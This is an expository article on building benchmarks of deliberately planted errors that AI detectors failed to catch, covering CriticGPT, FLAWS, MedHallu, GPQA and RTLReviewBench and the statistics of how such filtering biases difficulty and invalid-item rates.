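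Editing code by hand might leave a simple trace, so the team trained classifiers to tell altered code from good code. Small models struggled and performance improved steadily with size, which rules out a trace so plain that any model can learn it. The larger models may have understood the bugs better or picked up fainter traces, and we can't tell which from this result. The critics seem to have used something more than the classifiers did, because they still caught the bug about 54% of the time in the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong.

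The team tested critics on "inserted" bugs, which contractors added to the code, and "detected" bugs, which were natural errors in ChatGPT's code that an earlier rater had marked down and clearly described. The inserted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to catch. Contractors who reviewed code with detected bugs were more likely to write a comprehensive review, meaning one that included every clear and severe problem.

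The filter may not be the cause of this difference, because the two sets also differ in other ways. People had tried to make the inserted bugs subtle, and someone had already caught every detected bug. To isolate the filter's effect, the team would have needed a third set containing inserted bugs that nobody had checked against a critic.

The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python, typically spent around 50 minutes on a review, and could run the code and look things up. But they caught far fewer of the inserted bugs than CriticGPT did, and fewer than ordinary ChatGPT prompted to write a critique. McAleese and colleagues think the main reason was that the contractors made fewer comments. They also mention gaps in the contractors' knowledge of particular libraries and the difficulty of some bugs.

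The number of comments is a more convincing explanation of this result than the filter or CriticGPT's training. Critics that raised more problems caught more planted bugs, and on the detected bugs, where the team counted false claims, the models produced many more nitpicks and imaginary bugs than people did. The filter favoured bugs that the critics had missed at least once, so it worked against the models and cannot explain the result. CriticGPT was trained on bugs of the same kind, but the prompted ChatGPT was not.

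The models' advantage was smaller on natural errors. Raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs, but preferred CriticGPT's critiques only 63% of the time on detected bugs. CriticGPT had also learned to leave out many kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. On detected bugs, its critiques could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT's unless the researchers added a search step that favoured longer critiques. This may be partly because ChatGPT had received more training. CriticGPT was more comprehensive and less prone to false claims than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training.

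People still write the errors for some tests of this kind. In *SciReview*, a 2026 benchmark, experts plant a few conceptual errors in research texts that models then review. Several frontier models filter the errors into a baseline tier and a challenging one. Keeping both tiers allows the hard errors to be compared with easy ones, which isn't possible when the easy ones are discarded. GPT-5.4 found 62% of the errors on average. When a single false alarm disqualified the whole review, its score fell to 10%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 45%.

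### FLAWS: models write and filter the errors

In *FLAWS*, language models do all the work that OpenAI's contractors did. Xi and colleagues started with 623 papers from ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference, and ran the procedure once with GPT-5 and once with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model wrote errors, checked them and served as the reference detector only for its own errors. Each task ran in a new session, so the detector had no record of what the writer had done.

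The writer first listed the paper's main claims that evidence could prove false, then planted one error to undermine each. It had no list of error types to work from, because Xi and colleagues thought that a fixed list might not suit every paper. Early prompts had produced superficial mistakes, so the final prompt required a conceptual flaw that the paper's authors might have made, that fit the surrounding text, and that took graduate-level knowledge to find. A reader still had to be able to find it from the text alone. The writer could change several passages for a single error to keep the rest of the paper consistent with it.

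One of the papers studies reviewers who collude to get assigned each other's work, and claims that they can obtain up to 30% of the papers they want without being detected. Conferences assign papers partly by a score for how well a paper's text fits the reviewer, and in the original formula a reviewer's bid doubles that score. Gemini changed the formula so that a bid adds 0.1 instead. In one of the study's datasets, the average text similarity is 0.52, which gives a score of 0.26 without a bid. A bid raises this to 0.52 under the original formula, but only to 0.36 under the altered one.

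Such a weak bid would probably not win the colluders so many papers, but a reader has to work that out because no neighbouring sentence contradicts the new formula. When Gemini later reviewed the finished paper, it missed the error. Grok 4 quoted the formula, but only as the sixth of seven suspicious passages.

Each error had to pass five steps:

1. **Validity check.** The model rejects rewrites that openly announce an error or merely point out a weakness that the paper already had.
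2. **Difficulty forecast.** With the error and its explanation in view, the model judges whether a language model reviewing the PDF would find the error less than about 20% of the time. If not, the error goes.
3. **Insertion.** A program looks for the original passage in the paper's LaTeX source, the typesetting code behind the PDF. If the writer misquoted the passage too badly for the program to find it, the error goes.
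4. **Location.** The model lists every passage that the change makes wrong, including ones that it did not edit.
5. **Detection.** The model receives the altered source and the information that someone has tried to break one of the paper's claims. It quotes up to ten passages, the most serious first. If any of them matches by the word comparison, the error goes.

The filter for easy errors has two parts, the forecast in step 2 and the detection run in step 5. Xi and colleagues put each surviving error back into its paper and dropped any altered version whose PDF failed to compile. If a paper still had several altered versions, they picked one at random.

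| Errors remaining after | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 9,154 | 4,025 |
| Validity check | 9,105 | 4,008 |
| Difficulty forecast | 1,722 | 3,373 |
| Insertion | 1,358 | 2,971 |
| Detection run | 632 | 1,560 |
| PDF compilation | 468 | 1,287 |
| Choosing one per paper | 265 | 448 |

GPT-5 kept 7% of its errors through the end of the detection run, and Gemini kept 39%. Most of the difference came from the forecast, where GPT-5 rejected 81% of its valid errors as too easy before the detection run, while Gemini rejected 16%. The detection runs removed similar shares of the errors that reached them, 53% for GPT-5 and 47% for Gemini, so the difference in errors kept doesn't show that GPT-5 is a far better detector.

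The forecasts seem to have been poor. GPT-5 predicted that a model would rarely find the remaining errors, then found more than half of them itself. The comparison is slightly unfair because the detector was told that the paper contained an error, while the forecasts were about a reviewer given no warning. Nobody ran the detector on the 7,383 errors that GPT-5 rejected, and some of those may have been hard to find.

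The automatic validity check removed only about 1% of the errors, so the human check is better evidence that the errors are valid. Machine-learning researchers with graduate-level training examined two errors for each of 59 papers, one written by GPT-5 and one by Gemini. They judged 57 of the 59 GPT-5 errors and 53 of the 59 Gemini errors valid. For 29 of these papers, two annotators worked independently, and both accepted 57 of the 58 errors. The invalid errors in the full sample restated an assumption, reframed a simplification or pointed out a limitation the paper already had. The automatic check should have removed the last kind, because its prompt explicitly ruled out existing weaknesses.

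### Why GPT-5 found errors it had missed

Xi and colleagues gave the finished PDFs to five models from 2025, which could again quote up to ten passages each. The table gives the share of errors that each model found:

| Model | GPT-5's errors (265) | Gemini's errors (448) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 30.9% | 44.0% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 28.3% | 39.3% |
| Grok 4 | 19.2% | 25.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.5% | 25.0% |
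| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.6% | 23.4% |

Part of GPT-5's lead comes from quoting more passages. GPT-5 and DeepSeek typically quoted nine, and the other models four or five. When only the first three passages counted, GPT-5 found 19.2% of the 713 errors, and the other models found between 12.6% and 16.3%. The test has no unaltered papers as controls, so it cannot show how many of the other quoted passages were false alarms.

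It may seem odd that GPT-5 found any of its own errors at all, because an error entered that subset only if GPT-5 had missed it. It found 30.9% of them, more than any other model did. Gemini likewise found 23.4% of the errors that it had missed before. The second test differed from the filter in three ways that could have helped:

- The models read PDFs, while the detector had read LaTeX source.
- A match counted if either the word comparison or a language-model judge accepted it.
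- The models produced new answers, and a model that overlooks an error once may notice it on another attempt.

The looser match may explain much of this. If the word comparison performed in the filter as it had in the pilot, it missed about 180 of GPT-5's detections, or more than a quarter of the 632 errors kept. The estimate is rough because the pilot included only 42 detections and quotations copied from LaTeX source may match more closely. The second test should have been harder in one respect, because the prompt no longer revealed that someone had tampered with the paper.

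Chance must also have affected which errors survived the filter, since a detector given more attempts would miss fewer errors. Xi and colleagues ran the filter only once because of the cost and expected further runs to remove only a few more errors. That expectation is hard to reconcile with GPT-5's 30.9%, unless the change in matching explains most of that figure.

All five models found fewer of the errors written by GPT-5 than of those written by Gemini. Xi and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the results, excluding cases where a model searched for its own errors. The odds of finding an error were about 40% lower if GPT-5 had written it. They suggest that GPT-5 may write errors that are harder to find, or that Gemini may have let more easy errors through its filter.

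The counts fit the second explanation, because Gemini's forecast rejected so few errors, but the first could also be true. Swapping the filters would help to tell them apart. If GPT-5 screened Gemini's errors as strictly as its own and Gemini's were still easier to find, the writing would be the more likely cause.

GPT-5 found 30% fewer errors in its own subset, which contains errors selected because it had missed them, than in Gemini's. The three models that took no part in the filtering found 26% to 38% fewer, so there is no sign that the filtering made the subset especially hard for GPT-5. However, GPT-5 may have found its own style of error easier to recognise, which would have hidden such an effect.

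### Newer models

The October 2026 revision of *FLAWS* still gives results for only these five models. Several later benchmarks cite it but tested newer models on their own sets of errors. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 caught 59.8% of planted errors with a single prompt and 71.6% inside a tool that reviews a paper passage by passage. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions caught 81.1% of the errors in machine-learning papers. On the pairs of proposals from Ebadian and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 chose correctly in both orders 77.9% of the time.

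These rates don't reliably indicate how the same models would do on *FLAWS*, because its errors are of a different kind and had already got past a detector. Current models may well find many more of them than GPT-5 did. But a high score should be interpreted with caution because the original papers are public. Xi and colleagues warn that a newer model may have seen them in training, and it could then notice an altered formula by remembering the correct one.

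## How many chances the detector gets

Suppose a critic model finds the averaging mistake in the cyclist's answer in 80% of its runs. The chance that the filter keeps this error depends on how many times the critic runs and how many misses the experimenter requires. *FLAWS* ran its detector once, and under that rule the filter would keep the error 20% of the time. The contractors who wrote CriticGPT's training data needed only one miss in three samples, and under that rule the filter would keep it about half the time. If the rule required three misses out of three, the filter would keep it less than 1% of the time.

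A detector's results can vary considerably between runs. In *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI code review, two rounds with the same design found 15 and 20 of 24 planted defects. A filter that keeps only the defects the detector missed would have kept nine based on one round and four based on the other.

### Keep rules and their probabilities

Let p be the probability that a single run catches a particular error, and assume that the runs are independent. The probability of keeping the error is then:

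- missed in a single run: 1 − p
- missed at least once in three runs: 1 − p³
- missed at least twice in three runs: (1 − p)²(1 + 2p)
- missed in all three runs: (1 − p)³

| Chance that one run catches the error | Missed in one run | At least one miss in three | At least two misses in three | Three misses in three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 99% | 90% | 51% |
| 50% | 50% | 88% | 50% | 13% |
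| 80% | 20% | 49% | 10% | 0.8% |
| 95% | 5% | 14% | 0.7% | 0.01% |

The one-in-three rule mostly removes errors that the critic finds nearly every time. An error the critic catches in 20% of runs is only about twice as likely to survive as one it catches in 80%. Under the three-in-three rule, it is 64 times as likely to survive, so the resulting set is much harder.

The strict rule also needs many more rewrites. If the critic had an 80% chance of catching each error on each run, the experimenter would need an average of 125 rewrites to get one error that passes the strict rule, but only about two under the one-in-three rule. Both sets would be "errors that the critic missed", so that description means little without the number of runs and the number of misses required.

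### Why survivors are easier than they look

Whether the critic misses an error is partly luck. If it catches each of 100 errors half the time, one run misses about 50 of them, and a second run on those 50 catches about 25. The filter has removed half of the errors, but the remaining ones are no harder to catch than the ones it removed. The critic's detection rate on them was zero in the filtering run only because the experimenter selected the misses. This is an example of regression to the mean, the tendency of results selected for being extreme to be less extreme the next time.

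When some errors are harder than others, the filter does select the harder ones, but the survivors still look harder than they are. A common way to model this is to let p vary across errors according to a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to p^(a−1) · (1 − p)^(b−1). Its mean, a/(a + b), is the critic's detection rate on the unfiltered pool. Each miss has probability 1 − p, so requiring k misses in a row multiplies the density by (1 − p)^k. The result is another Beta distribution, with b + k in place of b, so a fresh run catches the survivors at this average rate:

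a / (a + b + k)

The table applies this to a pool with a = b = 2, where most errors are of middling difficulty.

| Misses required in a row | Share of the pool kept | Caught in the filtering runs | Caught by a fresh run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | – | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 0% | 40% |
| 2 | 30% | 0% | 33% |
| 3 | 20% | 0% | 29% |
| 10 | 4% | 0% | 14% |

Requiring three misses discards 80% of the rewrites, yet the same critic would still catch 29% of the rest on a fresh run. The one-in-three rule, which requires only one miss in three runs, would keep 80% of this pool, and a fresh run would catch 45% of those, barely lower than the original 50%.

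The size of the effect depends on how much the errors differ in difficulty. With a = b = 20, nearly all errors are about equally hard, and a fresh run catches 49% of those that the critic missed once. With a = b = 0.2, the critic either almost always or almost never catches most errors, and a fresh run catches 14% of those it missed once. The detection rate on the unfiltered pool is 50% in both cases, so an experimenter can't tell from that rate alone how much of the apparent difficulty will disappear.

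Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built *Humanity's Last Exam* from 2,500 expert-level questions that a group of language models had failed to answer correctly. Every model had to get a short-answer question wrong, but one could get a multiple-choice question right, to allow for a lucky guess. Four of these models later scored between 2.7% (GPT-4o) and 8.0% (o1) on the finished test. Phan and colleagues attribute these nonzero scores to randomness in the models' answers.

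Guessing may explain much of this. Multiple-choice questions with at least five options made up 24% of the test, so random guessing could add at most 4.8 percentage points to the overall score. Regression to the mean was therefore small. Most of the questions must have been ones these models almost never got right.

The same effect inflates scores at the top of leaderboards, where it is known as the winner's curse. The model in first place is probably good, but probably also lucky in the choice of tasks. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) examined SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 software tasks on which two models shared the lead with 79.2%, and estimated that luck had added 0.9 points to that score. Seven of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025 were smaller than 0.9 points.

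They also tested their correction on 14 benchmarks by ranking the models on half of the tasks and rescoring them on the other half. The top-ranked model's score was off by an average of 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 points after it.

Filtering understates the detector's ability. This distortion could be much larger than the one on a leaderboard, which makes the winner look too strong. A score on SWE-bench Verified averages 500 tasks, so most of the luck cancels out, but filtering typically relies on only one to three runs per error.

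The remedy is to measure how hard the surviving errors are to detect using runs that were not used to select them. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) ran each model eight times on 83 papers containing 91 known errors, then resampled those runs to estimate how many errors a model would find with one attempt and with four. With eight runs, an experimenter could use three for filtering and the other five to estimate how often the detector finds the surviving errors. The experimenter could also use the eight runs to count how many errors each of the other rules would have kept.

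### Detectors that repeat their answers

If a detector gives the same answer every time, p is either 0 or 1 for every error. Running it again catches none of the errors that survived the first run, so one filtering run is enough.

Some models often repeat their own scores. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small open models score 300 answers three times each. Llama 3 8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5 7B did so for 92.3%. But their scores correlated with the average human score at only 0.28 and 0.34, while the average correlation between two human raters was 0.97. A filter built on either model would select almost the same errors each time, but its choices might have little to do with what people find hard.

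Other models are less consistent. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of a model's verdicts differed from its most common verdict on the same pair. About 30% of pairs always got the same verdict, but for another 28%, more than a fifth of the verdicts differed from the most common one. Setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model choose its words less randomly, reduced the variation but did not remove it.

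In *Rating Roulette* (2025), even the most consistent model gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of cases on MT-Bench, a test of chat answers.

These experiments measured judgments of quality, and Yagubyan chose pairs of similarly good answers, so a detector's results may vary less when it looks for a definite mistake. But if a detector is stable on most errors and erratic on a few, nearly all of the regression to the mean after filtering will come from those few. Before settling on a filtering rule, the experimenter could run the detector several times on a sample of the pool to see how large that group is.

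### Panels with shared blind spots

An experimenter can also use several detectors instead of repeating one. There are three common rules for combining their results:

- **Unanimous:** keep the error only if every detector missed it.
- **Majority:** keep the error if more than half of the detectors missed it.
- **Graded:** label each error with the number of detectors that missed it, so that users can choose a cut-off later.

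The number of errors left after filtering depends heavily on the rule. Filtering with the best AI reviewer in Litvak's test would have left 29 of the 100 planted errors, and filtering with the worst would have left 70. Keeping only the errors that every system missed would have left seven.

Only seven errors got past all eleven systems, but that is many more than one would expect if the systems' misses were independent. The best system missed 29% of the errors and each of the other ten missed at most 70%, so independent systems would all miss a given error less than 1% of the time. Keeping only the errors that every system missed would also have changed what the test measures. All seven were deletions, so the test would have lost every inserted mistake and covered only missing information.

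Statisticians summarise this kind of overlap as an effective number of detectors:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here k is the number of detectors and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The effective number is k if the errors are uncorrelated and 1 if the detectors always fail together.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another in 1,000 pairs, and Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation, ρ, was 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if they were independent. Adding more models of this kind would hardly help, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, or about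 2.6.

Some of these sentence pairs are ambiguous, so the models may have agreed on a defensible reading rather than made the same mistake. But even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number was only 2.67.

Stronger models seem to overlap more in their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three together were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges made from five small open models, each with two prompts, were equivalent to about 3.5.

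The correlation has a large effect on a unanimous filter. If two detectors each miss a share q of the errors, they both miss this share:

q² + ρq(1 − q)

If two detectors each miss q = 20% of the errors, 4% of the errors get past both when their misses are independent, but 13% do when the correlation between their misses is 0.56. With that correlation, the second detector removes far fewer errors than the experimenter might expect, and many of the remaining errors reflect a weakness that both detectors share.

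Mixing strong and weak models reduces the overlap. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six frontier models, the effective number rose from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was less accurate than that of GPT, Claude and Grok alone, at 91.5% against 93.3% on the same comparisons. In a unanimous filter, a weak model helps only if it catches errors that all the strong ones miss.

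### MedHallu: grading errors by how many models they fool

Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MedHallu*, used a graded panel to build a set of 10,000 false answers to medical questions. They took the questions and correct answers from PubMedQA, a collection based on biomedical research, and produced each false answer as follows:

1. Qwen2.5-14B receives the question, the correct answer and background information. It picks one of four types of error and writes a false answer of about the same length as the correct one.
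2. GPT-4o mini, Gemma2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B each see both answers without the background information and choose the more accurate one. A model that chooses the false answer counts as fooled.
3. Another model checks that the two answers don't mean the same thing.
4. If the false answer fools nobody or fails the check on meaning, the program collects feedback on the problem and the writer tries again, up to a limit of five attempts.
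5. If every attempt fails, the program keeps the one closest in meaning to the correct answer and labels it "easy".

A false answer is "hard" if it fooled all three models, "medium" if it fooled two and "easy" if it fooled one. The paper gives two versions of the rule for keeping an answer. In the description of the method, an answer must fool a majority of the panel, while in the section on implementation it has to fool only one model. Only the looser rule allows an "easy" tier. The tiers are of similar size, so a majority rule would have removed roughly a third of the set.

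The last step makes the easy tier a mixture by adding answers that did not fool the detector. Some of these may be true. An attempt can fail because it means the same as the correct answer, and the program then picks the attempt closest to that answer.

Pandit and colleagues tested detectors on the finished set and reported F1 scores. F1 combines the detection rate with precision (the share of a detector's flags that are right) and is high only if both are. The table gives the scores without the background information.

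| Detector | On the panel? | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 0.844 | 0.758 | 0.625 |
| GPT-4o mini | Yes | 0.783 | 0.603 | 0.446 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 0.733 | 0.528 | 0.402 |
| Gemma2-9B | Yes | 0.693 | 0.512 | 0.347 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 0.679 | 0.515 | 0.372 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | No | 0.667 | 0.602 | 0.556 |

The tiers predict difficulty for most detectors, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, which were not on the panel. The panel members recognised some of the hard answers as false, although those answers had all fooled them before. Regression to the mean probably contributed, but the task had also changed from choosing between two answers to judging whether an answer was false.

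F1 can be misleading here. If true and false answers are equally common, a detector that calls everything false scores 0.67, which is higher than GPT-4o's score on the hard tier. This helps explain why Qwen2.5-3B, a very small model, seems to do well on hard answers. Just under half of its flags were right, so it was probably calling most answers false whatever their difficulty. Separate detection and false alarm rates for each tier would have made this clear.

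The difficulty also depended on the information the detectors had. When GPT-4o received the background information, its score on the hard tier rose from 0.625 to 0.811. Many of these answers were therefore hard because the detector lacked a fact, and a rater with access to the source might find them much easier.

### GPQA: non-experts fail and experts agree

People can also serve as the panel. Specialists wrote the 448 multiple-choice questions in GPQA, a 2024 test of biology, physics and chemistry. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled non-experts spent more than 30 minutes per question on average, with free use of the web, and got 34% right. Guessing among the four options would give 25%. Experts in the relevant field got 65% right.

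GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the test, contains the 198 questions that both expert reviewers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. The non-experts' failures show that a question is difficult, and the experts' agreement is evidence that its answer is right. An equivalent rule for planted errors would keep errors that specialists confirmed and most ordinary raters missed.

Luck affects human panels too. Two experts who guessed on a four-option question would both pick the right answer one time in 16. The expert reviewers' accuracy on the Diamond questions is 100% by construction, and a new pair of experts would almost certainly score lower. New non-experts would probably do somewhat better than the ones whose failures helped select the questions. Human accuracy on a filtered set should therefore be measured with people who took no part in the filtering, just as a model's accuracy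 should be measured with fresh runs.

### What people and models cost

Producing the 10,000 false answers in MedHallu took 26.5 hours on four graphics cards, plus the cost of using GPT-4o mini. One person working at the pace of GPQA's non-experts would need more than 5,000 hours to review that many answers, and a panel of three would need three times as many hours in total.

Strict rules widen the gap, because reviewers spend most of their time on errors that the experimenter then discards. Suppose each reviewer independently has an 80% chance of catching an error, and the experimenter keeps only errors that three reviewers miss. Reviewing can stop as soon as someone catches the error, so each error needs 1.24 reviews on average. But only one error in 125 gets past all three reviewers, so each error kept takes an average of 155 reviews. At half an hour per review, that is about 78 hours of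 work per test item.

People's judgments are more independent of one another than models' are. Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people is worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. That advantage is far too small to justify the extra cost, so it makes sense to use models for most of the filtering and people only for what remains.

Phan and colleagues worked this way. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts to write questions the models would get wrong, and about 13,000 questions succeeded and went to human reviewers. Each question got one to three reviews in the first round, at an estimated three to five minutes per review, for a total of 650 to 3,250 hours. Phan and colleagues also offered $500,000 in prizes to attract good questions.

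The short reviews also made the answers less reliable. Reviewers did not have to verify a solution in full if that would take more than five minutes, and Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public answers even after later corrections.

Screening with models first has another drawback in studies of human raters. The raters never see the errors that the models caught, so the experimenter cannot find out which of those errors the raters would have missed.

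## Rewrites that are not errors

The filter keeps invalid rewrites, such as the cyclist's answer with "180 minutes" in place of "three hours", because a good detector doesn't flag them. A change can also be harmless, such as "about 20 km/h" for "20 km/h", or impossible to check from the text, such as an added remark that a tailwind helped on the way back.

### How the invalid share grows

Suppose a model produces 1,000 rewrites, of which 950 contain a real error and 50 are invalid. The detector catches 80% of the real errors and wrongly flags 10% of the invalid rewrites. Removing the flagged rewrites leaves 190 real errors and 45 invalid rewrites, which raises the invalid share from 5% to 19%. If the detector instead catches 95% of the real errors, about 48 remain along with the same 45 invalid rewrites, and the invalid share rises to 49%.

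The general rule is simplest in terms of odds, the number of invalid rewrites for each real error:

odds after filtering = odds before × (1 − f) / (1 − d)

Here d is the share of real errors that the detector catches and f is the share of invalid rewrites that it flags. The filter multiplies the odds by 4.5 in the first case and by 18 in the second. The table gives the invalid share after filtering when f is 10%.

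| Real errors caught | 1% invalid before filtering | 5% invalid before | 10% invalid before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 9% | 17% |
| 80% | 4% | 19% | 33% |
| 95% | 15% | 49% | 67% |
| 99% | 48% | 83% | 91% |

If 1% of a writer's rewrites are invalid and the detector catches 99% of real errors, about half of the rewrites that pass the filter would be invalid. Checking a sample of the unfiltered pool is therefore a poor way to estimate how much of the finished set is invalid.

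Requiring several misses has a similar effect to using a better detector. If each run independently catches any real error 80% of the time and flags any invalid rewrite 10% of the time, about 8 real errors and 36 invalid rewrites get through three runs. In practice more real errors would get through, because some are much harder to catch than others, but each extra run still removes a larger share of the real errors than of the invalid rewrites.

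The build-up can also be small, as in *FLAWS*, where two annotators both accepted 57 of the 58 surviving errors they examined.

### What invalid rewrites do to a rater's score

A rater who approves an invalid rewrite has judged it correctly, but the experimenter records a miss. The apparent miss rate is:

(1 − s) × m + s × (1 − g)

where s is the invalid share, m is the rater's miss rate on the real errors and g is the share of invalid rewrites that the rater flags. A rater who misses 40% of the real errors and flags 10% of the invalid rewrites would appear to miss 50% in the set that is 19% invalid, and 64% in the set that is 49% invalid. A perfect rater would appear to miss 19% and 49%.

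Invalid rewrites can also reverse a ranking of raters. Suppose one rater flags 70% of the real errors and 5% of the invalid rewrites, while a more suspicious rater flags 60% and 40%. In the set that is 49% invalid, the first rater would score 38% and the second 50%. Counting a catch only if the rater's comment matches the planted error would help somewhat, but a suspicious rater may well object to the sentence that the writer changed.

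### Six bad pairs and half of the misses

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, November 2026) had this problem without using a filter. The benchmark tests whether language models can review chip designs written in Verilog, a language that describes how circuits behave. It began with 120 designs, each with a specification, a correct module and a buggy one. Most of the buggy modules were language models' failed attempts to write the design, and engineers inserted the bugs in the other 17 by hand. A reviewer saw the specification and one module, and judged whether the module was correct.

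The labels came from simulation. A testbench, a program that feeds inputs to a module and checks its outputs, had to pass the correct module and fail the buggy one.

Twelve models missed 118 bugs between them. Mahmud then examined modules that had failed only a few checks and found six that were labeled buggy but had sound logic. Three contained an explicit delay, so their outputs reached the testbench too late. The other three differed from the reference only at the start of the simulation. One of those disagreed with the reference on 2 of 100 checks, and all 12 models had judged it correct.

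Those six pairs were 5% of the benchmark but accounted for 59 of the 118 misses. The models accepted the six modules 82% of the time and the other 114 buggy modules 4% of the time. Both the proportions and the result are close to those in the worked example with the 95% detector.

The counts also show what a filter would have kept if any one of these models had served as the reference detector:

| Reference detector | "Buggy" modules it would keep | Of these, invalid | Invalid share |
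|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35 | 5 | 14% |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 5 | 56% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 5 | 83% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3 | 3 | 100% |

Llama missed more real bugs than there were invalid items. Gemini 3.8 Flash missed no real bugs, so filtering against it would have kept only invalid items.

The bad pairs had also produced a false finding. Ten of the buggy modules came from a fine-tuned model, and most reviewers seemed to miss 30% to 50% of them, which made that model's bugs look especially hard to catch. All of those misses came from the three modules with delays. Nine of the 12 reviewers missed none of the other seven.

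A detector that raises more false alarms removes more invalid rewrites. On the 114 remaining pairs, the models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct modules. If the 95% detector in the worked example flagged 59% of the invalid rewrites instead of 10%, the invalid share would be 30% instead of 49%.

Mahmud had three models judge each of the 228 remaining modules five times. Taking the majority verdict left accuracy unchanged or slightly lower. Between 93% and 94% of the modules received five identical verdicts, and most of those verdicts were correct. Claude Haiku 5.5 was wrong all five times on only two modules and gave mixed verdicts on 13, while GPT-5.4 was wrong all five times on 28 and gave mixed verdicts on 16. Repetition can therefore identify borderline cases, but it can't distinguish a module whose bug a model always misses from one that the model always rightly accepts.

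For 42 of the designs, Mahmud also compared the language models' own bugs with synthetic ones, each made by a single change such as swapping one operator for another. The reviewers missed 28 of 504 of the models' bugs and 9 of 504 synthetic ones. The bad pairs cannot explain this gap, because Mahmud had already removed them. Synthetic bugs may be easier to spot because each is one visibly odd symbol in otherwise good code, whereas a language model's bug is part of code written to look right.

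Invalid rewrites build up more when the errors are easy to detect. If 5% of the pool is invalid and the detector flags 10% of those items, these miss rates would give an invalid share of 46% after filtering the real bugs and 73% after filtering the synthetic ones. A writer whose errors are easy to detect therefore needs to produce fewer invalid rewrites than one whose errors are hard to detect to end up with the same invalid share.

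### Mislabelled items in other hard sets

When many models answer the same items, a wrong label leaves a recognisable pattern: the stronger models agree with it less often than the weaker ones. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used this to search 20,986 items from seven benchmarks, with answers from 114 models. Item response theory comes from educational testing and estimates the test-takers' ability and the properties of the questions together. Their version gives the probability that a model agrees with an item's label as:

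P = c + (d − c) · σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, a is how sharply the item separates weak models from strong ones, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The floor c reflects guessing. The ceiling d is the probability that an extremely strong model agrees with the label. A hard item with a correct label has a ceiling near 1, because a strong enough model will get it right. Land and Bikel fitted the curve to each item once with d = 1 and once with d = 0, and flagged the item if the d = 0 curve, which falls as ability rises, fitted better.

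GPT-5.4 read other models' arguments for and against each label, then judged 81% of the 874 flagged items to be mislabelled or a matter of taste, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. Leaving matters of taste aside, 95% of the 200 most suspicious items were mislabelled.

RM-Bench was the benchmark closest to a planted-error set. Its chat section pairs a good answer by GPT-4o with a variant containing injected factual errors, and people checked both answers. The method flagged 15% of the pairs in the easy version of this section, 13% in the normal version and 32% in the hard version. The hard version pairs a very short good answer with a long, well-formatted bad one, which seems to explain much of the increase. For a question about cooking escargot, for example, the "good" answer is a one-sentence summary and the "bad" one is a full recipe.

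In other cases, the injected error was the problem. One rewrite changes an Indonesian chicken dish from a "curry" to a "soup", which Land and Bikel consider a minor slip in an otherwise more authentic recipe. Some injections failed and left two answers with the same content.

On 27 items, all 108 models other than the specialised reward models disagreed with the label. Land and Bikel inspected these items by hand and judged 22 mislabelled and five matters of taste. A filter requiring unanimous disagreement from this panel would have kept exactly these 27 items, and a careful reader could reject the label on any of them.

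When strong models disagree with a label, the label may still be right. The method flagged six questions from GPQA Diamond, which Land and Bikel assume to be correctly labelled because experts had confirmed the answers. On these, weaker models seem to answer at random while stronger ones choose the same plausible but wrong option. The method also needs a large panel. With all 114 models, 98% of the 100 most suspicious items were mislabelled, but with seven models the figure fell to 71%, so the two or three models in a typical filter would be too few for this method.

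*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu et al., 2026) found a similar concentration of bad labels among hard items. GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of conversations in which one assistant makes a single mistake in a single turn. Twenty-one models then had to name the worse conversation, the turn and the type of mistake. A review of 120 of the 703 pairs on which the models' results differed found problems with 17, such as a second mistake or one that fitted several types. Most of the 17 were among the hardest pairs, so the paper drops the hardest 5% from the benchmark.

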